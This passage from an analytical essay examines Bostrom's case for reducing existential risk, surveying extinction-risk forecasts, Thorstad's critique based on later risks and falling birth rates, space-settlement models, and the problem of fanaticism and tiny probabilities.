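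But this is a guess, and Bostrom does not offer an estimate. He suggests that perhaps the most cost-effective step for now is to fund research into the risks and possible remedies. He also warns that efforts can backfire, because speculative warnings could give governments an excuse for aggression, oppressive security agencies or restrictions on civil liberties. The net result could easily be more existential risk. In the calculation, an increase in risk does exactly as much harm as an equal reduction does good. Enormous stakes are therefore a reason to act only if we have some idea whether our actions will raise or lower the risk.

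### How likely is a catastrophe this century?

The size of the existential risk matters because it limits how much risk we can remove. Natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes probably contribute little, since humanity has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If they had a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because no one would be left to observe the opposite result. Our long survival is also little evidence that technologies that do not exist yet will be safe.

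Bostrom cites two figures for his range of 10 to 20 per cent this century. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) summarized the guesses of people at a conference in Oxford that July, whose median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100. The poll was informal, and the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes. *Global catastrophic risk*, a reference article, repeats the advice to take it "with a grain of salt". The same article gives an earlier estimate by the philosopher John Leslie, who in 1996 put the risk at 30 per cent over five centuries, or about 7 per cent a century if the risk is constant.

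Bostrom's other figure comes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Its economists assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which compounds to 9.5 per cent over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). They needed a number for discounting the future and were not trying to estimate the actual risk, so the figure is weak evidence for Bostrom's range, even though it nearly falls inside it.

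Later researchers have asked for estimates of the risk more systematically. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, exchanged arguments and made forecasts. Rose Hadshar and the institute count 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The forecasters treated humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters'.

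Two newer surveys asked about different outcomes. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2 per cent, far above the median. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within five years. Humanity could recover from such a loss, so the panel's answers are not estimates of existential risk.

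| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 19% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment through AI | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, from any cause, by 2100, if AI advances rapidly | 15% |
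| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, caused by AI | 10% if AI advances rapidly, 2% if slowly |

It is hard to tell whom to believe. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, barely changed the views of either side in the tournament. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so, but their overall accuracy was similar. Forecasters who did well on these short-range questions were about as worried about the long run as those who did badly.

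The way researchers ask the question can greatly change estimates of extinction risk. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in a million") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A reader pointed this out in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such numbers. That is plausible, but the effect was so large that even a much weaker version would change their estimates substantially.

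Forecasters' disagreements about the size of the risk affect which dangers deserve attention first, but they hardly weaken Bostrom's case that some danger does. Suppose a programme could remove one thousandth of this century's extinction risk. If the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent is right, the programme would cut the risk by 10⁻⁵, which is worth 100 billion lives on the Earth-only estimate. In another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, while worried participants put it at 20 per cent. Removing a thousandth of the sceptics' figure would still be worth 12 billion lives. If the true risk were a million times lower than 1 per cent, the programme would be worth only 100,000 lives, and ordinary good works could compete.

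### When the risk assessment may be wrong

Scientists sometimes calculate that a disaster is so improbable that it seems safe to ignore. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. On the Earth-only estimate of future lives, a risk that small of losing the whole future would be an expected loss of a tiny fraction of one life.

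Bostrom argues that we cannot simply put such a number into the calculation. He relies on Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, whose paper he cites in its 2010 version. They point out that a safety report can only give the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. The probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

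Suppose a report gives the chance of disaster as one in a billion. We think there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The case where the report is sound then adds about 10⁻⁹ to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

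One flawed argument in a thousand is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics and knew that lives depended on their prediction. They still expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

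A collider safety study shows how small chances of error can add up. Physicists had calculated that an American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, had less than two chances in a billion per year of producing a kind of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of it. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the risk they had calculated. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The physicists had taken the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but any observers must live on a planet that has survived. The error was harmless, because the corrected bound was even lower, under one in a trillion per year.

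Mangano objected to the whole approach, telling Ord, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord and colleagues discuss an example of this worry, that we could never prove it safe to drop a pencil. They answer that since nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This is a good answer for pencils, but critics of a collider could at least describe a mechanism. Even then, the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails is the number we know least about, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

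More research can reduce the problem. Physicists offered several arguments that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would be safe, each meant to hold if the others failed. One is that the black holes would evaporate. Another is that if they were stable and dangerous, cosmic ray collisions would also have produced them, and they would have destroyed dense stars that we can still observe. The chance that all of these arguments are flawed is much smaller than the chance that one of them is.

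Ord and colleagues show how strict the safety standard becomes when everyone's life is at stake. Suppose we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Counting only the 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed must be below 0.15 per cent. If we also count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, it must be below one in a billion. It is hard to imagine what evidence could justify that much confidence if our best argument for safety has failed.

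The correction matters only for very small probabilities. It might change an estimate of 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent, so it gives no reason to raise the forecasts for this century. But it is a problem for Bostrom's own smallest numbers. If someone calculates that a project would lower existential risk by 10⁻²⁰, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is vastly greater than that, and if there is one, the project might raise the risk. Before relying on the figure at all, we would need good reason to think that errors in the two directions balance.

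### The side effects of saving a billion lives

Bostrom also thinks that saving a billion lives would indirectly affect the total amount of existential risk, and that the size of this effect, whether good or bad, is "almost certainly larger" than the direct benefit.

On the Earth-only estimate, changing the probability of existential catastrophe by 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, is worth a billion lives. A billion extra people would affect economic growth, politics, scientific research and the pressure on natural resources. It would be surprising if these effects changed the probability of catastrophe, over the whole future, by less than that. Bostrom gives no evidence for the claim, but it is quite plausible if we accept his estimate of what is at stake.

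It is less clear what we should do about this effect, because Bostrom does not say whether it would be good or bad. Suppose saving the billion lives would either raise or lower existential risk by one in a million. The indirect effect is then 10 billion lives lost or gained, ten times the direct benefit. If both directions are equally likely, the expected indirect effect is zero, which leaves only the direct benefit of a billion lives saved. But if there is a 55 per cent chance that the risk goes up, the expected indirect harm is (0.55 − 0.45) × 10 billion, or one billion lives, which cancels the direct benefit. At 56 per cent, the calculation would count against saving them.

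Few people would let a billion others die because of such a slight suspicion. On the larger estimates of the future, a far slighter one would still outweigh a billion deaths. Someone who accepts the calculation could answer that we cannot reliably tell a 55 per cent chance from a 45 per cent one, and should therefore go by the benefit we can see. But the same answer would undermine many projects for reducing existential risk, whose long-run effects are also hard to foresee. To favour those projects over saving lives today, we need better evidence about whether they raise or lower the risk than we have for ordinary good works.

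## Does the calculation survive once later risks are counted?

For his smallest estimate, 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom assumes that if humanity escapes catastrophe now, it will survive for the billion years Earth remains habitable. But a catastrophe could happen in any of those ten million centuries. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that Bostrom and others greatly overvalue cuts in existential risk because they neglect these later dangers. He also thinks they are too quick to assume that people will keep having enough children.

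Thorstad wrote the paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and the journal *Ethics* accepted it. For the sake of argument, he grants the total view and the use of expected value, and he treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. He disagrees with Bostrom about how long humanity will last and how many people will live, so someone who shares all of Bostrom's ethics could still agree with Thorstad.

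### Ten million centuries

Thorstad distinguishes period risk, the chance of catastrophe within one period such as a century, from cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole span. If the period risk is r in every century, humanity survives N centuries with probability

(1 − r)ᴺ

and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. At 1 per cent a century, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 centuries but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000.

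Bostrom values a cut of 10⁻⁸ in existential risk at 10⁸ lives. If he means cumulative risk, the multiplication is correct, because the cut adds 10⁻⁸ to humanity's chance of lasting the full billion years. Thorstad accepts this but finds it misleading. After such a cut, humanity must have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, and if the risk is constant this means

(1 − r)ᴺ ≥ 10⁻⁸, where N = 10,000,000

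Solving for r gives at most 1.84 × 10⁻⁶, or about two in a million per century. (Thorstad's own figure is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, but the difference doesn't affect his point.) Ord's estimate for the present century is one in six, about 90,000 times higher. If the risk were 20 per cent per century, the chance of lasting a billion years would be less than 10⁻⁹⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰.

We can do little about the risks of the year 500,000, but we can try to make this century, and perhaps the next few, safer. Thorstad therefore asks how valuable that would be.

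### What one safer century is worth

Suppose that 10⁹ people live in each century, as in Bostrom's Earth-only case, and that the risk is always r. If we count a century's lives only when humanity survives it, the expected number of future lives is

10⁹ × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] ≈ 10⁹ × (1 − r)/r

Suppose we cut this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ and leave later risks unchanged. If humanity survives this century, the expected number of lives, including this century's and all later ones, is 10⁹/r. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by 10⁻⁸, so it is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹/r, or 10/r lives.

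| Risk in each century | Expected future lives | Value of cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 × 10⁹ | 50 lives |
| 1% | 10¹¹ | 1,000 lives |
| 0.1% | 10¹² | 10,000 lives |
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |

At 20 per cent, the cut is worth two million times less than Bostrom's figure, and less even than the 80 lives we get by counting only the 8 billion people alive now.

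The table also implies that cutting existential risk this century is worth less if the risk is high and stays high, because a humanity that we rescue now will probably die out soon afterwards. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent a century should value the same cut a hundred times less than someone who puts it at 0.2 per cent. This is surprising because people who want us to take existential risk seriously usually argue that it is high. Thorstad develops the point in *High risk, low reward* (2023), an article in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

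A high risk may be easier to reduce. If a programme removes a fixed share of this century's risk, say a tenth, then r cancels out and the programme is worth a tenth of a century's lives, whatever the level of risk. But even removing all of this century's risk would then be worth only one century of human life, which is a great deal by ordinary standards but hardly astronomical.

Thorstad tries other ways to recover the larger figure. He lets the value of later centuries grow with the square of the time elapsed, since they might be better or more populous. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and five million times if it is 0.02 per cent. Growth therefore strengthens the case mainly for people who already think the risk is low. He also considers an action that cuts the risk in every future century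 by 90 per cent, from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. This would be worth 45 present centuries, but it is hard to think of anything we could do now with such a lasting effect.

Background risk, the danger from everything a project does not address, also affects cost estimates. Thorstad recalculates a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined a $250 billion programme that removes 1 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, 10 billion people would live on the Earth for a million years. If the biological risk is 2 per cent a century, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. With a total risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme also reduces biological risk only in the present century, it costs $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. This result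 depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure. If the total risk were only 1 per cent a century, all of it biological, the cost would fall from $250 to $25.

### Falling birth rates

Bostrom's assumption of a billion people may be less cautious than it sounds. Thorstad says that Bostrom is asking how many people the Earth could support, but the number who will live there depends on how many children people choose to have. The average number of births per woman fell from more than five in 1965 to about 2.3 in 2022. Demographers expect the population to peak by 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion, and then to shrink.

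Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. If we ignore early deaths, each generation is then 83 per cent as large as the one before. If the first generation has 4 billion people, the total for all time is 4 billion/(1 − 0.83), or about 24 billion. Geruso and Spears get 20 to 30 billion future lives, even without a catastrophe. If no more people than that will ever live, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in existential risk is worth at most 300 lives.

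On this view, preventing extinction is also less exceptional. Thorstad reports an argument by the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden that a war or famine in the coming decades might reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. Raising the birth rate could matter as much as preventing a catastrophe, at least on the total view.

The projection is reasonable for a century or two but much more doubtful over the longer period the argument needs. If each generation were 83 per cent the size of the one before, 8 billion people would become fewer than a million after about 50 generations. For that to happen, no sizeable community could keep replacing itself for roughly 1,500 years. In the discussion of Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues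 that selection will probably raise fertility again eventually, since people who want large families leave more descendants.

Thorstad answers that fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and that children often don't share their parents' wish for a large family. He is also sceptical that technology will help, because birth rates fell while washing machines and fertility treatment spread. These are good reasons to doubt a quick recovery, but much weaker reasons to think the population will never stabilize at a billion. Even a 1 per cent chance that it will would add 10¹⁴ lives to the expected total if there were no other risks. Thorstad himself says that digital minds programmed to value expansion might fill the available space much more readily than humans would.

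### If the danger passes

The calculation of 50 lives assumes that the risk stays at 20 per cent for ever. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that it falls to almost nothing after this century, 10¹⁶ lives are at stake in that case. A cut of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk is then worth 0.01 × 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶, or a million lives. The other 99 per cent of the probability adds only about 50 lives.

Optimistic possibilities dominate the sum because we average the number of future lives, which is very large if the risk is small. Matthew Rendall gives a less extreme example in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. The Stern Review assumed a 0.1 per cent annual chance of extinction, but the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. If we find both views equally credible, and take Ng's figure to be exactly a tenth of Stern's, the risk per century is either 9.5 per cent or 1 per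 cent. In Bostrom's Earth-only case, these risks give 9.5 billion and 99 billion expected lives, an average of about 54 billion. A constant risk of 1.8 per cent per century, much closer to Ng's view than to Stern's, would give the same number.

Ord makes a similar reply to Thorstad in an online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He agrees that lasting a billion years requires a tiny risk in each period, but says that Bostrom's argument needs only some chance that risk will fall that low for reasons other than the project being evaluated. Ord points out that the nautilus family has survived for 500 million years, so such low risks occur in nature. He thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of reaching them would be enough for Bostrom's argument, and that the true chance is much higher.

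The nautilus is rather weak evidence, since we notice it because it survived and, unlike humans, it doesn't invent weapons. A one-in-a-million chance is also too small for Bostrom's smallest case, where it would make the reduction in risk worth only 100 lives. But Ord's logical point is right, because Thorstad's requirement of two in a million per century applies only if we are sure that the risk is constant, which we aren't.

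The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. How much it helps Bostrom's case depends on how soon and how far the risk falls. The table gives the value of a 10⁻⁸ cut in this century's risk if the hypothesis has a 1 per cent chance of being true and the risk is 20 per cent a century until it falls. It leaves out the roughly 50 lives the cut is worth whether or not the hypothesis is true.

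| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 1,000,000 lives | 410,000 | 14,000 | 18 |
| One in a million | 100,000 | 41,000 | 1,400 | 2 |
| One in 10,000 | 1,000 | 410 | 14 | Less than 1 |

Ord estimates the natural risk in the next century at one in 10,000, so returning to the level of danger that our ancestors faced would not be nearly enough. The risk has to fall far below anything in human history, and it has to do so fairly soon. Thorstad illustrates why timing matters with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. If it will last all year, the person is almost certain to die whatever they do, and should try to enjoy the time that is left.

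### Why the risk might fall

Bostrom expects the risk to fall after technological maturity, perhaps to an extremely low level, and gives four reasons in his discussion of subsequent ruination. Once humanity has many self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet cannot kill everyone. Fewer dangerous technologies will be left to discover. A mature civilization would also be superintelligent, or have superintelligent advisers, and so would be better at foreseeing dangers and planning against them. Finally, if lasting success requires global coordination, a civilization that has reached maturity in good order will presumably be capable of it.

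Bostrom does not say when any of this will happen. His reasons concern the period after technological maturity, and the table shows how much value would be lost if reaching it took 50 dangerous centuries.

Thorstad doubts that space colonies would help soon enough. They would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts total existential risk this century at one in six, and almost all of that comes from human activities. People who could kill everyone on Earth with an engineered disease could probably get it to Mars. Colonies around other stars would have years of warning, because nothing travels faster than light, but Thorstad expects settling them to take many millennia. This is a strong objection to the idea that the time of perils will be short, but a weaker objection to the idea that the risk will eventually become very small.

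There is a similar disagreement about technology. Thorstad says that if new technologies have made our time so dangerous, more powerful ones should make later centuries worse. Bostrom claims that the supply of discoveries will run out. Both could be right if the risk rises for a long time before it falls.

Economic growth might reduce the risk sooner. Thorstad discusses a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which consumption increases existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under certain conditions, the risk then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

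Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that it applies to the risks that worry people most, which come more from new technology than from consumption. Safety research can also create dangers of its own. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also direct one towards the Earth. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, whereas real countries have a strong incentive to let others pay for global safety.

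Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad complains that they say little about how this would happen or how much it would help. He tries to estimate the effect of one kind of wisdom, global unity. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people began to care about everyone, it would be protecting twenty times as many people. For China or India, which each have more than 15 per cent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. These gains would be welcome, but the risk has to fall by a factor of many thousands.

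Thorstad leaves out the possibility that most resembles Bostrom's third reason. In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that artificial intelligence could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. This is a large gap, since many people who think existential risk is high now think so because of AI. They often expect that if the transition to superintelligence goes well, it will provide the means to control most other dangers. Thorstad has not shown that they are wrong, but they need more than a general belief that AI will be powerful, because it would have to suppress every serious risk for millions of years.

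In an online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a 2022 working paper by Thorstad, one commenter argues, without predicting what technology will do, that a time of perils, in which risk is high and then falls, is plausible. The commenter reasons that humanity's past risk must have been low. If it is high now, it might stay high or fall again, and the commenter sees no reason to think a fall much less likely. An individual's risk of death often rises sharply and then falls, as during an infection, and it rarely stays at one in four for many periods in a row.

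Another participant replied that the risk might also oscillate or keep rising, and that Thorstad's opponents need it to fall both early and very far. The first commenter admitted overlooking oscillation, and had trouble thinking of cases where a person's risk ends up far below where it began. The exchange gives us good reason not to put the chance of a time of perils at one in a billion, but we can't tell from it whether 1 per cent is about right.

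A civilization that became very safe would also have to stay that way. Thorstad calculates that if one generation runs a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average risk per generation down to one in a million. No generation can force its successors to be careful. Ord agrees that this is a serious problem, and suggests a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget. If the risk were 10 per cent this century and halved every century after, humanity would have about an 81 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. It is unclear whether any institution could enforce such a budget.

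### Does settling the stars make up for the risk?

The calculations so far have assumed that humanity stays on Earth. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney asks how low later risks must be for the case to hold if our descendants may settle other stars. He compares two ways of spending a million dollars. The first is certain to provide 10,000 years of healthy life, roughly what a good health charity might achieve. The second slightly raises the chance that humanity will survive the next thousand years.

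Later events may cancel the difference that the longtermist project made. If we prevent extinction in 2100 but humanity dies out in 5000, the project's benefits stop then. In Tarsney's more optimistic model, people begin to settle the stars in a thousand years and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, the value of each year soon becomes enormous. The longtermist project then does more expected good if the annual chance of a cancelling event is below 0.000135, or about 1.3 per cent a century.

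If humanity instead stays on Earth, the project is worthwhile only if the annual risk is below about 0.000000012, according to *Paper summary*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is roughly one in 800,000 per century, and the summary says an Earth-bound civilization would probably face a higher risk. The prospect of settling the stars therefore makes the project worthwhile at a risk about 11,000 times higher.

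Thorstad thinks that Tarsney's settlers move too fast, because colonists would have little reason to leave a new planet until it became crowded. If each planet takes a thousand years to fill and the next star is five light years away, humanity expands at a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The risk then has to be below about 0.15 per cent a century, about a ninth of the earlier threshold. This is still about 1,000 times higher than the threshold for staying on the Earth, so the correction weakens the case, but settling space keeps its advantage.

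Tarsney does not settle on a single figure for the risk. He concludes that longtermism looks robust for anyone who simply maximizes expected value and accepts very small chances of astronomical payoffs. For everyone else, the case for it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious. This seems fairer than saying that the later risks either destroy Bostrom's argument or make no difference to it.

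### How many zeros can the argument lose?

The most direct recent reply to Thorstad, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2025), relies on the size of Bostrom's largest numbers. He assumes only a 10 per cent chance that a state of almost no existential risk is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else would destroy humanity before it reached that state. These assumptions make preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable, but he argues that this hardly matters if the future might hold 10⁵² lives. He treats falling birth rates in the same way. If there is a 1 per cent chance that our descendants will try to create as many happy lives as possible, the expected number falls by only another factor of a hundred.

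In an interview quoted in the discussion of Mathers's question, Thorstad says that his critics give this answer to each of his arguments, saying that their estimate could lose a few more zeros without changing the conclusion. He accepts that this is often true when the arguments are taken one at a time. His strategy is to combine the reductions from all of them.

Another commenter on Mathers's question, Vasco Grilo, points out that preventing extinction in one year may only postpone it to the next. All the calculations above assume that if we prevent a catastrophe, humanity's later prospects are as good as if the threat had never arisen. But a world that barely avoids an engineered plague may still have the same laboratories and the same people willing to misuse them. The most important number here is how much a cut in near-term risk changes humanity's chance of reaching lasting safety, and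 Grilo knows of no detailed model of it.

Suppose we give a 1 per cent chance to risk falling early and almost to zero, a 1 per cent chance to the population staying stable at a billion, and a 10 per cent chance to Grilo's worry being unfounded. Multiplying these probabilities reduces the value of a 10⁻⁸ cut in existential risk, on the Earth-only estimate, from 100 million lives to 1,000. This assumes that the three are independent, which may be too pessimistic, since a civilization that could end most existential risk might also find it easier to keep its population stable.

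If each 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk saves 1,000 lives, a trillion dollars would have to lower this century's risk by about 0.2 percentage points to do as much good as a charity that saves 200 lives per million dollars. Before these corrections, two millionths of one percentage point was enough. A trillion dollars, well spent, could quite possibly achieve the larger reduction, but showing this would now require evidence about particular projects. Using Bostrom's estimate of 10³² lives among the stars would avoid the need for that evidence, because 10²⁷ lives would remain after dividing by 100,000. The argument would then depend on how likely our descendants are to settle so much of the universe, and on whether even a very small chance of it should decide what we do.

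## Should tiny chances of enormous value decide what we do?

Bostrom makes two claims that need very different support. The first is that existential risk deserves a great effort, which is plainly true if the risk this century is anywhere near the 10 to 20 per cent he reports. The second is that cutting the risk by only 10⁻²⁰ is worth far more than saving a billion lives.

We can accept that a 10 per cent danger matters without trusting any calculation about very small chances. A programme that lowered the risk by one percentage point would have one chance in a hundred of saving everyone, and people routinely insure their houses against smaller dangers. But to prefer reducing the risk by 10⁻²⁰ to saving a billion lives, we have to trust expected value at extreme odds. If we use Bostrom's 1 per cent chance that a future of 10⁵² lives is possible, the reduction has a 10⁻²² chance of securing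 that future. Bostrom leaves the problem of such small chances unresolved.

Fanaticism is the willingness to give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. If the sure good is worth v, a chance p of a prize worth more than v/p has a higher expected value, however small p is. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also states the idea for disasters, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

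### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, had already presented this problem in a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its contents. Pascal declines because he puts the chance that the mugger is honest at about one in a thousand. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal finds the larger promise much harder to believe.

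The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can provide any finite number of happy days. Pascal admits to a one in 10 quadrillion chance (10⁻¹⁶) that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸). The expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

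Pascal's mistake may be giving every promise the same probability. If he had lowered the probability at least as fast as the promised reward grew, as he began to do when the mugger offered money, no promise would have been worth his wallet. This is a sensible way to treat strangers who want something from us, but it is less clearly right for the size of the future, because the number of minds the universe could support does not depend on anyone's wish to take our money. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how slightly an everyday act might affect it. The 10⁻²² chance in Bostrom's calculation is a million times smaller than the chance Pascal gave the mugger.

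### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that we cannot escape the problem just by giving up expected value. They imagine you on your deathbed, where God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket that gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², and you die that night.

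There are three possible responses. You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism, or "recklessness" as Beckstead and Thomas call it. You can be timid and say that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower probability. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, and so deny that "better than" is transitive.

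The paradox does not depend on these particular numbers. Suppose that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Then we can start with a sure good and reach any probability above zero in a finite number of slight drops, raising the prize enough each time to make the new gamble better than the last. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the sure good.

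Beckstead and Thomas say little about rejecting transitivity, but doing so creates an obvious practical problem. If the devil offered you all 50,001 tickets at once, each would be worse than some other ticket, so you would have no best choice.

Timidity looks less attractive once we consider which trades it rejects. Suppose a timid theory implies that a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number. A machine saves 1,000 lives if someone wins a raffle, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. An engineer changes the machine so that a win usually saves 10,000 lives, but one time in a hundred the machine malfunctions and saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. The engineer then raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a malfunction to 998, and continues in the same way. After 1,000 changes, a win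 saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if the machine works and none if it malfunctions, so the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving anyone. The timid theory implies that this machine is no better than the original, even though every change seemed to improve it.

Fanaticism has strange results too. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible payout adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although every payout is finite. Someone who ranks gambles by expected value would therefore trade any payout they won for a new ticket, even though the new ticket is no better than the old one was before the draw. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatical theory has the same result for some gamble, unless it violates the more basic principle that one option is at least as good as another if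 it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

The possibility of infinite value makes the problem worse. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too, and this holds for any odds above zero. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could use their vast resources to build a utopia, but if they were fanatical, they would probably devote nearly everything to research into infinite value for as long as they had any doubt that it was impossible. This might make little practical difference today, because a flourishing civilization is best placed to find infinite value if it exists. A fanatic would still want to prevent extinction, but mainly for the sake of that remote possibility.

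### The case for accepting fanaticism

Most philosophers who discuss fanaticism treat it as a reason to reject any theory that implies it. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. In his main example, you can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research that has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He shares the intuition that the research is the wrong choice, but he gives it little weight because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than an operation with no risk. The study shows that we should not ignore chances of 1 per cent, but it hardly shows that we should act on chances of 10⁻²².

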